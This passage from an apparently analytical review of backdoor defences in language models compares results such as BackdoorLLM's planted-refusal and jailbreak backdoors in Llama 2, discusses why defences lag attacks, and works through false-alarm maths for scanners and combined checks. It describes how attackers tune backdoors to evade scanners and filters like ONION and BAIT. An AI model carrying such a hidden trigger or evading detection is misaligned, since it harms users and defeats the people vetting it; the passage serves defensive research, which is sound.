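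This makes sense for the film-review classifier. If a hostile review contains "cf" and is labelled "positive", only "cf" can explain the label, so the model learns a separate feature for it. If the review really is positive, as in clean-label poisoning, the praise also explains the label, and the trigger gets mixed with the features for praise. BEEAR and CRoW look for something separate, so they have less to find in this case. The explanation fits the results, but the paper doesn't show that changing the mix of features would make a given defence succeed or fail.

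Zeng and colleagues conclude that the problem is structural, and that one fixed assumption is unlikely to work for poisoning with false labels and poisoning with correct ones. Their own defence is evidence against a strong version of that conclusion. It finds the features whose activations on incoming texts differ most from those on a small clean set, then resets them to their values in a reference model. With the public base model as the reference, the average attack success rate was at most 8.1% for false labels and 9.6% for correct ones.

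These results probably overstate the defence's effectiveness a little. For each backdoor, Zeng and colleagues report the lowest ASR they could reach with little loss of accuracy, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't choose the settings that way. In the hardest case, the ASR was still 28%. The tests used classification-style tasks and didn't include an attacker who knew the defence. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker might spread the backdoor over less noticeable features.

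### When the defence depends on the output

In models that write text, whether a defence works can depend on the attacker's goal. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) used five kinds of data poisoning to plant backdoors in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Some backdoors made the model refuse ordinary requests, and others made it comply with harmful ones, which the paper calls jailbreaking. The figures are the average attack success rate (ASR) over the five attacks.

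| Defence | Refusal | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Storing weights at lower precision | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changing how the model picks tokens | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CRoW | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% |

Compared with the paper's earlier results for jailbreaking, which average 84.2%, five of the six defences had practically no effect. The paper's table of defences makes all six look somewhat useful because it gives the undefended jailbreaking rate as 96.1%, but its undefended figures are identical to the paper's earlier results for a different task, misclassifying sentiment.

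CleanGen, which replaces tokens to which a second model assigns low probability, left a 42% compliance rate on harmful requests with the trigger, but it was more effective than that figure suggests. The backdoored models complied with 33% of harmful requests even without a trigger. The trigger raised that rate by about 51 points, and CleanGen removed 42 of them. Most of the remaining compliance came from a weakness in the models' safety training, which a backdoor defence can't be expected to fix.

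The gap between the two columns may arise because a planted refusal is much the same text every time, while a harmful answer depends on the request. Li and colleagues suggest another cause, that fine-tuning itself may weaken the model's safety training. In either case, a method that works well against planted refusals may not stop jailbreaks, even with the same triggers and model.

### How to measure a lag

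Researchers often say that defences lag attacks without explaining how they would measure the lag. One measure is the time between the publication of an attack and the first defence that stops it. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) attacked models that fill in blanked-out tokens across a text instead of writing from left to right. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) followed about six months later. But the second paper also cites another attack on diffusion language models, so the delay depends on which attack it is measured from.

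How far defences lag also depends on what counts as stopping an attack. The syntactic trigger from *Hidden Killer* appeared in 2021. On film reviews, the z-score filter partly stopped it in 2023, and SEEP stopped it in 2024. For a firm that holds the training data, the delay was therefore two years if a partial defence counts and three if it doesn't. The delay continues for a firm that can only filter inputs with ONION. Researchers found defences against the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* within the same year, though partly by assuming that the defender knows the bad behaviour.

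A second option is to count how many known attacks have a tested defence. Zhou and colleagues list no tested defence for several attacks on language models, including MEGen and PoisonPrompt. An empty entry could mean that existing defences fail against the attack, or only that nobody has tried them on it. Li and colleagues didn't test any defence against backdoors made by editing weights or by adding false reasoning steps, because they found no public code for such a defence.

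Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers that propose backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading conferences on AI and security. Those conferences published three such papers in 2020, when the early review described defence as far behind. They published 24 in 2022, 51 in 2023 and 48 in 2024. A shortage of papers can no longer be the main reason for any lag, although most of this work is on images.

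### Why defences might be slower

The most common explanation for why defences lag is that the attacker moves last. Someone who plans to upload a backdoored model can download the published scanners and adjust the backdoor until it passes them all. With poisoned data, the defender can move last, as Souly and colleagues point out, but this helps less if the defender only uses filters that the attacker could have tried beforehand.

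Weak tests are another likely cause of the lag. Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of defence papers consider an attacker who knows the defence (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences), although their introduction says that researchers almost never test against such attackers. Still, the five attacks that papers use most often all date from 2021 or earlier, and only nine of the 183 papers report how stealthy the attacks were. A defence can pass tests like these and then fail when an attacker changes only how long the backdoor is trained, as Yan and colleagues did.

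A defence that passes easy tests may still fail against simple attacks. When Abad and colleagues ran their own experiments on images, BadNets, one of the oldest and simplest attacks, still had an attack success rate of 93.8% against one clustering defence.

Defences also have gaps because research long focused on classifiers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that an attacker can now plant a backdoor during pre-training, instruction tuning or training on human feedback, or through examples in the prompt. A method that searches for a trigger separately for each label is hard to apply to most of these attacks.

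Many defences also need data or models that their users don't have. According to Abad and colleagues, nearly 60% of defences work on a finished model, when the user may have no training data. Yet many methods assume access to clean training data, and others need extra models, often trained from scratch. An attacker who plants a backdoor by poisoning needs only a dataset and somewhere to publish it.

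Finally, defending can take a lot of computing, and researchers rarely report how much. A defender has to repeat the work for every model or input, while an attacker builds a backdoor only once. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the running time of most defences grows with the square of the problem size. One diagnosis method tests 62,599 candidate phrases on each model. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of computing for 2,798 successful experiments, or about an hour and a half each, and these were on image classifiers rather than language models.

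### Why the lag may look larger than it is

Publication habits make attacks look stronger than they are. A new attack is easier to publish if existing defences fail to stop it, so attack papers usually include a table showing those failures. Attacks that ONION stops mostly stay unpublished. Defence papers have the opposite bias, since they report success against existing attacks. The side that published most recently therefore tends to appear ahead, and anyone who judges the field by its newest attack will conclude that defences lag.

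Attacks also get weaker when other researchers try them on new models. In *BackdoorLLM*, a method that edits a model's weights directly made GPT-2 misclassify 99.5% of triggered film reviews. On Llama 3 8B, the rate was 61% with the trigger and 48% without it. Another attack alters a model's internal activations to make it comply with harmful requests. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model complied with 25% of these requests under attack and 28% otherwise.

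Attackers also had trouble with subtle goals. A trigger modelled on *Sleeper Agents* made four models refuse requests between 45% and 93% of the time, but it slanted their opinions only 5% to 13% of the time. This supports the reply that subtler attacks are less reliable, though other triggers slanted opinions much more reliably. Larger models aren't always safer. BadChain, the attack that adds a false reasoning step, produced the attacker's answer on 9% of grade-school mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and on 84% with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

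Some defences are also ahead of attacks in one respect. BAIT, for instance, should in principle work against triggers that nobody has invented yet, as long as they lead to a fixed text. Zhou and colleagues describe attacks and defences as developing together, which fits this record better than the idea that defences trail attacks by a steady delay. Still, the evidence supports the view that, at any given time, attackers have more kinds of backdoor available than defenders can reliably counter, especially for generated text.

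### Using more than one defence

Combining several defences can cover some of the gaps in each. This helps less than it seems to when backdoors are rare, because each extra check also adds false alarms.

Even one good check has this problem. Suppose that one downloadable model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 95% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. The share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is

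$$\frac{0.95\times0.001}{0.95\times0.001+0.05\times0.999}\approx0.019$$

Out of 100,000 models, the scanner correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 4,995, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Showing that a scanner's rate is that low would require testing it on about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms, but Microsoft's researchers tested theirs on 13.

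Suppose a firm has two checks, each of which misses 20% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If their errors are independent, both checks miss the same backdoored model only 4% of the time ($0.2\times0.2$), but at least one of them flags a clean model 9.75% of the time ($1-0.95^2$). The firm can reject a model when either check flags it or only when both do.

| Rule | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models with a backdoor |
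|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 80% | 5% | 1.6% |
| Either check raises an alarm | 96% | 9.75% | 1.0% |
| Both checks raise an alarm | 64% | 0.25% | 20% |

The "either" rule suits a firm that can easily find another model, since rejecting a clean one does little harm. For a firm that has to investigate every alarm by hand, the "both" rule is more suitable, though it misses more than a third of the backdoors.

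Independence is a strong assumption. If both checks rely on the same regularity, they may miss exactly the same backdoored models, so flagging a model when either check flags it would still miss 20% of them. False alarms could still rise to 9.75%, because the checks may make different mistakes on clean models. PICCOLO and DBS, which both search for a trigger, seem more likely to fail together than BAIT and an input filter like ONION.

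Even the 4% is optimistic against an attacker who knows both checks, because they will look for a backdoor that both miss rather than pick one at random. Combining different checks helps mainly because the attacker then has to avoid several regularities at once, and may have to accept several of the drawbacks in the first table. An attacker who evades ONION with a sentence pattern and BAIT with a variable output gives up control over the exact words but may still have a reliable trigger.

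Researchers have rarely tested sample inspection and model inspection together. Abad and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of defences combine stages, such as filtering the data and then inspecting the finished model, and fewer than 1% cover every stage. Combining defences can add little when they check for similar things, as Xue and colleagues showed by running a series of filters against their hidden "James Bond" trigger.

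In their image experiments, Abad and colleagues tested a few methods that examine both the inputs and the model's parameters. One of these, Metasift, was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet, where it reduced the ASR to 1% or less and kept accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. But on a smaller set of photographs, it stopped the hardest clean-label attack only by lowering accuracy below 10%. Because Metasift is a single method, these results don't show how often two separate checks would miss the same backdoor.

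For text, Cheng and colleagues describe ParaFuzz, which uses PICCOLO to reconstruct a stand-in trigger from the model and then uses that trigger to tune a filter for incoming texts. This combines model and sample inspection, but the filter depends on PICCOLO's results. If PICCOLO finds nothing useful, the filter has poor examples to learn from.

Cheng and colleagues recommend that firms scan a model before using it and filter its inputs once it is in use. They also suggest taking a majority vote among models from different sources. If a firm used three film-review classifiers from unrelated suppliers, a review containing "cf" might trigger a backdoor in one, but the other two would outvote it. The firm wouldn't need to know the trigger or which classifier had the backdoor, but it would have to run three models on every review.
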